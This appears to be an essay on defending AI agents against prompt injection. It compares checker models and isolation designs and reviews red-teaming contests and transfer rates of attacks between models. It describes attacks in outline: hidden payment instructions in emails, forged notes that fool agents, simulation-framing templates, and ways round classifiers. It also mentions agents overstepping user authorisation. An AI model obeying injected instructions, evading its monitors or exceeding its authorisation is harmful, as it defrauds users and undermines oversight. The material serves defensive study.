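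Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could withstand a strong attacker, and deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Their results are therefore good evidence that A and B overlap for these systems, but weaker evidence about how much computing power an attacker needs to find the overlap.

There is better evidence about cost, on newer models, from Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. These researchers at Google DeepMind note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fall for fewer than 1 percent of the attacks replayed from the public contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They then set sixteen AI agents to work together on each of 100 new scenarios, sharing notes and making up to 320 tries in total. The strongest attackers were copies of Gemini 4 Argon:

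| Target model | Scenarios beaten within 150 tries | Scenarios beaten within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |

Against Gemini 4 Argon, the attackers seem to have improved as they went along. They had beaten 13 of the 100 scenarios by the 150th try. If every try had the same chance of success, they would have beaten about 26 by the 320th, but they beat 34. With only 100 scenarios, chance could explain part of the difference.

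When Kurakin and colleagues used smaller, weaker Gemini Flash models as attackers, none of them beat Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 tries. Feedback helped here too, as one of the Flash models beat Argon in 8 percent of scenarios once it could read Argon's reasoning.

These rates may overstate the danger to an agent that pays invoices. The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health measurement while the agent was booking a tutor. A model might be more careful with money. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections that Google places around its models. In a smaller test with those protections on and harmful goals, a different attacking model succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios, although it had just 25 tries at each.

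### Strings that transfer and skills that transfer

Recent models resist old attacks but are still vulnerable to new ones. This suggests a distinction between a transferable string, which is a fixed text that works on several models, and a transferable skill, which is the ability to write a new text that works on a model the attacker hasn't attacked before. An attacker may have the skill even if none of its strings work on more than one model.

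In an early experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model against nine others, then replayed the attacks it had found for each one against the other eight. These attacks often failed because the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. But GPT-Red, the attacker produced by the full project, could also beat models and systems that were not used in its training. Training against a variety of models seems to have helped, since an attacker trained against only one tended to learn a narrow range of attacks.

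Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, tested how well such a skill carries over. They trained a small open model with 4 billion parameters to attack three OpenAI models in order of difficulty, finishing with GPT-5.6-Terra. The trained model then attacked six models it had never practised on, writing up to ten injections for each of 560 test cases without feedback from the new target.

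| Target model | Success of a single try | Cases beaten within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| A Qwen model trained to resist adaptive injections | 49.0% | 87.1% |

Before training, the same attacker had failed completely against five of the six and had beaten Muse Spark in 0.2 percent of cases. Further practice against Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's rate of success within ten tries to 82.3 percent. It then beat the next version, 1.3, in 73.9 percent of cases without practicing on it, even though Meta had reported that the new version was more resistant.

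The attacker succeeded on 21.4 percent of its tries against GPT-6-Luna and beat 47.3 percent of cases within ten tries. At that rate per try, it would have beaten about 91 percent if every case had been equally easy. Instead, it succeeded repeatedly on some cases and hardly ever on others. It beat 80 percent of the software-development cases, the kind it had trained on, but only 15 percent of the shopping cases. On some tasks, more tries may therefore help the attacker much less than you would expect from its average success rate.

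Practice on weak models was also poor preparation for attacking strong ones. An attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano, the easiest of the three, to GPT-5.6-Terra ended up beating Terra in 1.6 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent for an attacker that faced an intermediate opponent in between. An attacker who can practise only on a weak agent may therefore not learn to beat a much stronger adviser.

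Yin and colleagues attacked one model at a time, so they don't report how often a single injection would fool two. The trained attacker succeeded on a single try 18.3 percent of the time against GPT-5.6-Terra and 21.4 percent against GPT-6-Luna. If the two models failed independently, the same injection would fool both about 3.9 percent of the time, or about once in 26 tries. However, both models were acting as agents rather than reviewers.

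A developer who tests an adviser by replaying known attacks learns only whether those attacks transfer. The adviser could resist all of them and still be fooled within a few tries by an attacker that writes new ones.

### Failed attempts can give the attacker away

Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that no model is immune to prompt injection and described its goal as making attacks harder and more costly. By that standard, an adviser can be worth having even if a patient attacker would eventually fool it, especially if the firm treats each rejected payment as a warning.

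Suppose that the firm permanently shuts out the attacker the first time the adviser rejects a payment, and that nobody notices emails that fail to fool the agent. Each try then has a 0.05 × c chance of success and a 0.05 × (1 − c) chance of setting off the alarm. The probability that success comes first is

0.05c / (0.05c + 0.05(1 − c)) = c

If the firm acts on the first rejection, the attacker's patience no longer matters. The attack succeeds 5 percent of the time if the agent and adviser fail independently, and 50 percent of the time if the adviser fails in half the cases where the agent does. If the firm waits for ten rejections, those chances rise to about 40 percent and 99.9 percent. A firm that responds quickly therefore has good reason to care about c, even against an attacker who would otherwise have unlimited tries.

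Detection can be a serious obstacle for attacks that need very many queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports automated attacks that took 660,000 to 800,000 queries on accounts exempt from bans, and recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across all their traffic.

But an attacker can make many of the failed attempts where the firm won't see them. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, along with a simulation to practise on. After rehearsing there, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cancelling another customer's order. An attacker who can rent both of the models a firm uses can rehearse against them in much the same way. The firm then receives only the finished email, for which c may be close to 1 even if it was low for the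 early drafts. The rehearsal won't be perfect, because the attacker doesn't have the firm's instructions or past correspondence.

An attacker can also spread attempts across many targets. If 400 firms use the same agent and adviser and each receives one email, the attacker can expect one success at the odds in the first row of the cost table, and no firm sees more than one warning. The model supplier might notice the pattern, but only if it can compare activity across customers.

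### One email has to satisfy two models

An email that fools both models has to meet two conditions, which can make it harder to write or less useful to the attacker. The best measurements come from Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, in which separate classifiers screen for dangerous information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found 13 serious weaknesses in an older system in 695,000 queries, or about one per 53,000. They found two in 226,000 queries to a newer system, whose classifier reads each answer together with the question. That is about one per 113,000, though a rate based on only two findings is uncertain.

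In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that made the final version of the system answer all eight target questions in detail. Paid testers also failed to find one for an intermediate version, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. AISI reports that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, yet its testers broke every system they examined.

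Evading a classifier can also make the attack less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that disguise both the question and the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and to 49 percent with the other. This drop hurts an attacker who wants expert instructions much more than one who wants a payment, because an agent doesn't need to reason well to send money to an account number.

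A well-designed check can hold up better than most when the attacker adapts to it. *AttriGuard* (2026) tested a defence that tries to determine whether outside text caused the agent's proposed action. The attacker knew how the defence worked and which actions it had blocked. Across 61 sampled cases, attacks succeeded much less often against this defence than against the three strongest alternatives.

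How much harder the second condition makes the attack depends on whether it conflicts with the first. An email that fools the agent by openly ordering it to pay also gives the adviser a reason to object. But a convincing story about an overdue invoice may fool both models, with little extra work for the attacker.

A check that depends on wording may not be a real obstacle to an attacker. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested forged notes that persuade an agent it has already completed a safety step. A text filter gave no protection once the attacker knew which phrases it looked for, and on two GPT models the attacker got past the filter with the first batch of notes. A different check ignored what the notes said and verified whether the step had happened. It blocked all 300 adaptive attacks on each model, because rewriting a note couldn't change its decision.

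## The case that what the adviser sees matters more than which model it is

An attacker can fool an adviser only if the attacker's words, or something the agent derived from them, reach it. On this view, a developer should think less about which model to use as the adviser and more about what to show it. Even a copy of the agent's model could be a useful adviser if it reads different material and answers a different question.

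### Three advisers for the same email

Suppose the user tells the agent to pay the £480 the firm owes its printer, Northgate. One email in the inbox contains hidden instructions for AI systems to send £4,800 to another account, and the agent proposes that payment.

An adviser that reads everything the agent has read, as Anthropic's advisor tool does, receives the attacker's text word for word. The attacker can therefore address the adviser too, perhaps by claiming that someone has already cleared the payment. But this adviser also has all the evidence, so it can notice the hidden text or compare the account number with the one on earlier invoices.

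A developer could instead show the adviser only the agent's summary. This removes the original wording, but the agent has already read the email by the time it writes the summary. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, warned that a model that reads untrusted text may pass on an injection, intact or altered, in its own output. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) describes a case where a model rewriting a poisoned file kept the planted instruction and made it look official. In the invoice case, the agent might write in its summary that Northgate has changed its bank details. The adviser can't tell whether that claim came from Northgate, the user or a stranger, and it can't see that the email had hidden text. In that respect a summary is worse than the original, because it removes the signs of an attack and may keep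 the false claim.

The most restricted adviser sees only the user's request and the proposed action. The email can then influence it only by changing the action. If u is the request, x is the email and a(x) is the action the agent proposes after reading it, the adviser's verdict is

V(u, a(x))

Any two emails that lead to the same payment look identical to this adviser, so trying many versions of an email doesn't improve an attacker's chance of fooling it unless some of them change the payment. A payment has few parts to change, but free-text fields such as the payment reference give the attacker more room, because the agent may fill them with the attacker's words.

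What this isolated adviser can no longer judge depends on how much the user's request settles:

| User's request | Payment the agent proposes | What the isolated adviser can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise this week's email | £4,800 to a stranger | The user asked for no payment |
| Pay Northgate the £480 we owe | £4,800 to a stranger | The payee and amount are both wrong |
| Pay Northgate the £480 we owe | £480 to the attacker's account, in Northgate's name | Nothing looks wrong without Northgate's real account number |
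| Pay every invoice that arrived this week | £4,800 to a stranger | Any payee could be legitimate |

In the last row, the user has allowed the emails in the inbox to determine who gets paid, but the adviser can't see the inbox. The adviser must either approve payments it can't assess or block legitimate ones.

### Designs that separate reading from acting

Willison proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

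If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as VAR1, has the quarantined model summarise it and stores the result as VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display VAR2. It sees neither the email nor the summary. The quarantined model's output can go back to the privileged model only if the controller can verify it, for example when it is a choice from a fixed list of categories.

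In Willison's design, the model that chooses the actions doesn't read the email. With an isolated adviser, the model that reads the email also proposes the action, and a second model that hasn't read the email checks it. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, unpleasant to use, and would lose its protection if one mistake let untrusted text through.

This design also has a gap, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Researchers at Google DeepMind considered a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model gets the address from the quarantined model, which reads the notes. If the notes contain an injection, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model will then follow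 its original plan and send the document there, without ever seeing the address. An injection in an invoice email could redirect a payment in the same way.

DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes this gap by recording where each piece of data came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which others. An account number that the quarantined model extracted from an email remains marked as coming from that email. A policy might allow payments only to trusted accounts and require the user's approval for the rest. No language model checks whether the payment complies with the policy, so an attacker has no second model to fool at that step. However, people must write and maintain the policies, and they may start approving everything if approval requests come too often.

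*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) draws a general principle from such designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways to apply this principle, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
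|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the data that the actions handle |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to its actions before reading any untrusted data | Change the contents of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | Get its own document misclassified |
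| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | Tamper with whatever the quarantined model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that handles the data, as in CaMeL | Alter data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has chosen an action | Affect that choice, but not the reply |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' map-reduce example is close to the invoice case. An agent must find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounts department. If it reads the files itself, one could contain instructions to send private documents to an attacker. Instead, the system gives each file to a separate model that can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly classified as an invoice, and they point out that an attacker could get the same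 result by supplying a real one. Isolation therefore stops hidden instructions from reaching the agent, but it doesn't stop a convincing fake invoice.

They think an email assistant would lose little usefulness by planning first, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what the emails say. But the details of those actions often do. If the user asks the assistant to answer an attacker's email, hidden text could still get it to look up confidential information and conceal it in the reply.

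In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a program outside the model gives each piece of text a level of trust based on the channel it came through, regardless of how the text describes itself. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted input then can't authorise an action, provided that the program and the labels are sound. The proof doesn't cover what the model writes, which can only be measured. Further steps that strip commands out of untrusted text raised the share of answers that resisted injection from 27 to 94 percent, and the figure was 87 percent when attackers adapted to the defence.

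### A checker that cannot read the email

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker much closer to an isolated adviser. It examines every tool call the agent proposes. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a cleaned record of earlier steps, but none of the raw text the agent retrieved. It checks whether this kind of assistant should use the tool at all, whether the action serves the user's goal and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. If a call fails the check, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise it.

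On AgentDojo, the simulated office environment that Hofer and colleagues also used, the most effective of seven hand-written injection styles succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4o agent 45.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent with the checker in place. Removing the check on the user's goal raised the success rate of injections to 13.3 percent, and removing the check on details raised it to 8.9 percent.

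Ying and colleagues also changed the model that did the checking. Fewer than 4 percent of attacks succeeded with any model they tried, including inexpensive ones. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of model can matter less than what the model sees. However, the researchers used old agents and stock attacks, and did not test attacks optimised by automated search.

They also compared the isolated checker with one without isolation, using injections that told the checker to ignore its security rules. The agent completed 86.9 percent of its legitimate tasks with the isolated checker and 54 percent with the other. The unisolated checker's main fault was blocking legitimate work along with the injection. Reading hostile text can therefore make an adviser too suspicious as well as too trusting, and a firm will probably switch off an adviser that rejects half its payments.

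### Checkers in use in Chrome and Claude Code

Google and Anthropic have both put isolated checkers into products. In Chrome, the planning model reads web pages and chooses the next action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether that action serves the user's stated goal, and can veto it. Both are Gemini models, so Google is relying on the difference in what they see. Parker credits Willison's pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations, and says the critic cannot be "poisoned directly from the web". A hostile page could still mislead the critic indirectly, by influencing which action the planner proposes.

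After a veto, the planner receives feedback and tries again, and it can hand control back to the user if it keeps failing. A version of the critic also decides whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent may visit it. As a further safeguard on payments, Google's agent is supposed to ask the user for permission before completing a purchase or have the user take the final step. Parker gives no error rate for the critic.

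Anthropic has published error rates for Claude Code, its programming agent. In a setting called auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan. The classifier is also a Claude model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes the results of those calls because hostile text usually arrives in them. It also removes everything the agent writes about its own actions, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision with a claim like "the user implicitly approved this".

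Suppose the agent reads a file that tells it to send the project's passwords to an outside address for validation, and then tries to do so. The classifier doesn't see the file, but it doesn't need to, because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. The second stage cuts false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through:

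| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of an overeager agent) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In each of the 52 cases, the agent was trying to help and went further than the user had authorised; none was an attack. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had the relevant evidence and recognised the danger, but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorised the action. For instance, the user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a code change without agreeing to overwrite the project's history.

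Anthropic also tested the classifier with more and less of the transcript. When it could read the agent's messages and the results of tool calls, it did worse on the overeager cases. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version but blocked things the user had clearly requested. At least in this test, the user's messages were worth including, but adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse overall.

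Some attacks can avoid the classifier or reach it by another route. The agent can edit files inside the project without the classifier's approval, since the user can review and undo those changes later. The agent can also delegate work to a second agent, and the first agent's instructions then look to the classifier like a user's request. If an injection had shaped those instructions, the work would look authorised. To prevent this, Anthropic has the classifier check each task when the agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the real user asked for.

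### How often the checkers fail together with what they check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human reviewers. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission request. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had rejected.

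From these figures, we can calculate that auto mode missed 110 of the 910 dangerous commands the testers approved, or 12.1 percent. It missed 11 percent of all the commands, so the two sets of failures were close to independent, which makes sense if they had different causes. The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 percent after fifty or more requests, whereas auto mode's rate stayed the same. But nobody had designed these commands to fool either a person or a model, and an attacker who tried to fool both might find more commands that did.

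The same article reports a test with real injections. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, using attacks optimised against an older Claude model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded on average when the newer Claude models ran with no checks.

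The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative because the agent failed more often. Attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time when it had full access and 5.8 percent of the time when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. If the reviewer was the only relevant difference, about 31 percent of the attacks that would have fooled the agent also got past the reviewer. An adviser's value depends on this conditional probability, but the estimate is rough. It comes from a single agent and reviewer, and OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

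### Acting and approving are different mistakes

This view also holds that the adviser's task matters. Because the adviser approves or rejects actions rather than taking them, an explicit order to pay may work on the agent but give the adviser a reason to object.

Ying and colleagues found that models can often recognise an injection when asked about it directly, yet follow the same kind of instruction while working on a task. A copy of the agent's model might therefore reject a payment that the agent proposed, even after reading the same email, because it is answering a different question.

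Using a different model as the adviser gives less protection against a convincing lie, which may fool both models. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) also found in *Know Thy Judge* that models used as judges have their own weaknesses.

### Using a shared weakness as an alarm

A developer can turn a shared weakness into a defence because the two models do different jobs. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, noticed that jailbreaks made for large models often work on very small ones. If a small model gives a harmful answer to a prompt, the prompt is probably a jailbreak, and a system can block it before it reaches the large model.

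Researchers used three automated methods to make 30,000 jailbreak prompts aimed at three open models, two of which had about 70 billion parameters. They then tried the prompts on six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates varied widely, but the small models almost never gave unsafe answers to harmless prompts, so even an occasional unsafe answer was a useful sign of a jailbreak.

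In the finished system, a small model writes 20 draft answers to each prompt, and a safety classifier reads each draft together with the prompt. The system refuses the prompt if the classifier flags at least four drafts (more than 15 percent). This can work even if the jailbreak only sometimes transfers to the small model. If it fooled the small model 30 percent of the time and the drafts were independent, at least four drafts would be unsafe about 89 percent of the time.

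The system missed an average of 32.4 percent fewer jailbreaks than the same classifier reading only the prompt. It missed 17.38 percent fewer than the classifier reading the large model's actual answer, although that advantage varied widely across combinations of attack and model. It handled 98 percent of harmless prompts correctly, the same as the prompt-only classifier. It caught attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the large model's answer could take minutes.

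The average combines very different results for different attacks. With the better of the two small models that Cai and colleagues used, missed jailbreaks fell by 57 percent for adversarial suffixes but by only 7.74 percent for AutoDAN, a method whose prompts can read like ordinary text. An injection in an invoice email is usually ordinary text, so the suffix result may be a poor guide to how well such an alarm would catch one.

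For this purpose, the small model should share the large model's weaknesses, because a jailbreak that fools only the large one would go undetected. An attacker would therefore want to write such a jailbreak. Cai and colleagues think that would be hard because the two models split text differently, but Nakkiran made this kind of attack on image classifiers.

A similar alarm could protect the invoice agent. A small model with no access to the bank would read each email, and the firm would hold any email that made the small model try to send money. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, uses a related idea.

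### What an adviser loses by seeing less

The main objection to isolation is that it leaves the adviser with less information. Anthropic accepts one example of this as a drawback. If the agent tries to delete a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search result or made it up.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent that runs a standard command to clear out old files and rebuild the software. In one project, the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, it deletes the source code and its history, because someone has changed a configuration file. The command is the same in both projects, so an adviser that sees only the request and the command cannot tell the two cases apart, however capable it is.

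Their solution, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the project and shows the adviser a short report of what happened. The system keeps the result if the adviser approves and otherwise restores the project to its earlier state. They tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3 percent with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1 percent of the harmless versions, while advisers that relied on the text tended to block harmless and dangerous versions alike. Asking for a prediction of what the command would do reduced harm but not false alarms, while showing the adviser what happened reduced both.

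One of the six systems was Claude Code's auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its result doesn't measure Anthropic's own version. Caper's adviser isn't isolated from attackers, because it reads shortened tool results that may contain their text, and its only protection is an instruction not to obey what it finds there. The experiment shows that better evidence helps the adviser, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could use the extra text against it.

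The designers of isolated checkers have two main answers to the objection. Parker argues that the critic has less context but "a simpler job", since it only has to approve or reject an action. That holds when the user's request is enough to decide whether to approve the action, as in the first two rows of the invoice table, but not when the user has told the agent to pay whatever invoices arrive.

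The other answer is to give the adviser more facts without giving it more of the attacker's text. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic let the classifier see details from the system itself, such as whether a code repository is public and whether the user has unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, it caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

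For the invoice agent, the equivalent is a list of suppliers and their bank details that incoming email cannot change. The adviser could then reject a payment in Northgate's name to an unknown account without reading the email. A trial run like Caper's would be less useful, since the firm cannot undo a payment. The list doesn't help with a new supplier, where someone has to decide whether the bill is real.

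A checker that looks only at actions also misses harm done through what the agent tells the user. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard that examines tool calls. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that did their harm through the agent's reply still succeeded 30.2 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent without the guard. An agent that has read the false invoice might propose no payment but tell the user that Northgate has a new account number. If the user believes it and updates the supplier list, the isolated adviser will approve the next payment to the attacker, because that payment now matches both the request and the firm's records.

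## How often an attack on one agent works on another model

Two public contests come closest to measuring how often an email that fools an agent would also fool its adviser. In each, people competed to write attacks on AI agents, and researchers then replayed successful attacks on other models, including rival companies'. The email in the invoice case would also be written by a person, unlike machine-made suffixes, which seldom work outside one model family.

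Transfer rates in the second contest ranged from zero to 81 percent, which suggests that transfer depends on the pair of models. If models learned the same weaknesses, most attacks should work on most models. Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten a weak model hardly ever worked on the most robust.

### The spring 2025 contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest that began in March 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated jobs. In one job, the agent was a medical clerk that was not allowed to show a user another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke the rules repeatedly in every job. Participants could talk to the agent directly or, in some jobs, plant instructions in material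 it would read. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for direct conversation.

The researchers then took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were vulnerable to many of the same attacks. Some models, including o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks that had worked on almost any other model. The researchers saw "a risk of correlated failures across different AI systems" in these results.

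Attacks found on OpenAI's o3 were among those that transferred best, possibly because the organisers added o3 late, when entrants already had attacks that worked on other models. If an entrant refined an attack on several models and then used it to beat o3, it would count as an o3 attack even though it already worked on the earlier models.

Better evidence of transfer comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, two models that weren't in the contest. The researchers selected 4,700 strong attacks and tested them on 19 models, including these two. One attack per scenario made the models break the rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario raised the figure to nearly 100 percent for most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, although none had been written with those models in mind.

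### The second contest and its 2,679 replays

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* covers a later contest on planted instructions. Its 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Each entrant saw the whole conversation up to the point where the agent would read the planted text, and knew which action to trigger. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

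By that measure, success ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents took harmful actions more often than this. Gemini 2.5 Pro took them in about 16 percent of attempts, and about half of those also met the other conditions for success. The same calculation gives a harmful action rate of about 2 percent for Opus 4.5. In the invoice case, the rate of harmful actions is the relevant one, because the money is gone whether or not the agent mentions the payment.

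For the replays, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. That gave them 2,679, which they ran on the 13 models and two others. (Models that can't read images faced 2,449 of them.)

| Model facing the replayed attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier (Amazon) | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | 35% |
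| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

These averages include attacks replayed on the same model they had already fooled, which substantially raises the figure for Opus 4.5. Its 2.5 percent represents about 67 successful attacks, and at least 22 of those came from the 44 that had fooled it in the contest. Of the 2,635 attacks that had fooled other models, fewer than 2 percent fooled Opus 4.5.

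The averages also mostly reflect attacks on weak models. Seven of the more vulnerable models supplied 70 percent of the collection, while Opus 4.5 supplied under 2 percent because so few attacks had beaten it. Sorting the attacks by the model they had originally beaten is more informative:

| Attacks that had beaten | Number of attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
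| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% on replay | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

At least 95 of the 276 attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, about a third, failed on every closed commercial model.

### How much of the asymmetry is arithmetic

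Some of this lopsidedness would appear between any two models that differ in robustness. Suppose we send the same 10,000 emails to a robust model that falls for 50 and a weak one that falls for 850, which are the rates at the two ends of the contest. If 35 emails fool both, they make up 70 percent of the robust model's failures but only about 4 percent of the weak model's. For any models A and B tested on the same emails,

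P(B fooled given A fooled) / P(A fooled given B fooled) = P(B fooled) / P(A fooled)

Here the weak model fails 17 times as often as the strong one, so the transfer rate from strong to weak must be 17 times the rate from weak to strong, whatever the reason some attacks work on both.

The overlap, which the formula does not specify, was large in the contest. If the two models failed independently, about 4 of the 10,000 emails would fool both, or 8.5 percent of those that fool the robust model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44 percent of the time on every other model, even though no more than 8.5 percent of the attempts made against any model during the contest succeeded.

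The researchers think an attack must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to overcome strong safety training, whereas simpler tricks are enough for a weak model. It may also be that an attack good enough to fool the most robust model is good enough to fool the rest, as with the crude and skilful emails imagined earlier. The replays can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a weaker adviser would miss many of the attacks that got past a robust agent.

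The figures for Opus 4.5 are also imprecise. With 44 attacks, an observed rate of 44 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 30 to 59 percent, and 81 percent with about 67 to 90 percent. Even these ranges assume that the attacks were independent, which they weren't. Entrants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios in the main rounds, so many of the 44 attacks must share a scenario, and some probably share an author.

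The zero for Qwen3 VL's attacks is more reliable. Allowing for rounding, at most one of the 276 attacks worked on Opus 4.5, which would be unlikely if the true rate were much above 2 percent.

### One template, nine models

The researchers also searched the collection for attacks with nearly the same text. The largest group contained 63 attacks by one person, who told the agent in each that it was inside a simulation. Together, these attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Four smaller groups of attacks each worked on five to nine models.

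CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such families of attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. If so, an attacker with a reusable template could fool both an agent and its adviser without knowing which models a firm had chosen.

The author could adjust the wording for each of the nine models, so a single version may not have fooled them all. The count is therefore partly evidence that the author's skill transfers between models, whereas an email that must fool both an agent and its adviser at once has to use the same wording for both.

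### Four pairings of agent and adviser

The contest results can be turned into rough estimates of joint failure. The table below multiplies each agent's failure rate in the contest by the share of its successful attacks that also worked on the adviser's model:

| Agent | Adviser | Agent fooled, per 10,000 attempts | Adviser fooled, given agent fooled | Both fooled, per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
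| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 850 or fewer | 0% | 3 or fewer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 100 | at least 12% | at least 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Any of the other models | about 50 | 44–81% | 22–41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A second copy of Opus 4.5 | about 50 | at least 50% | at least 25 |

These are estimates for comparison only, because the researchers did not choose the replayed attacks at random from all the successful ones.

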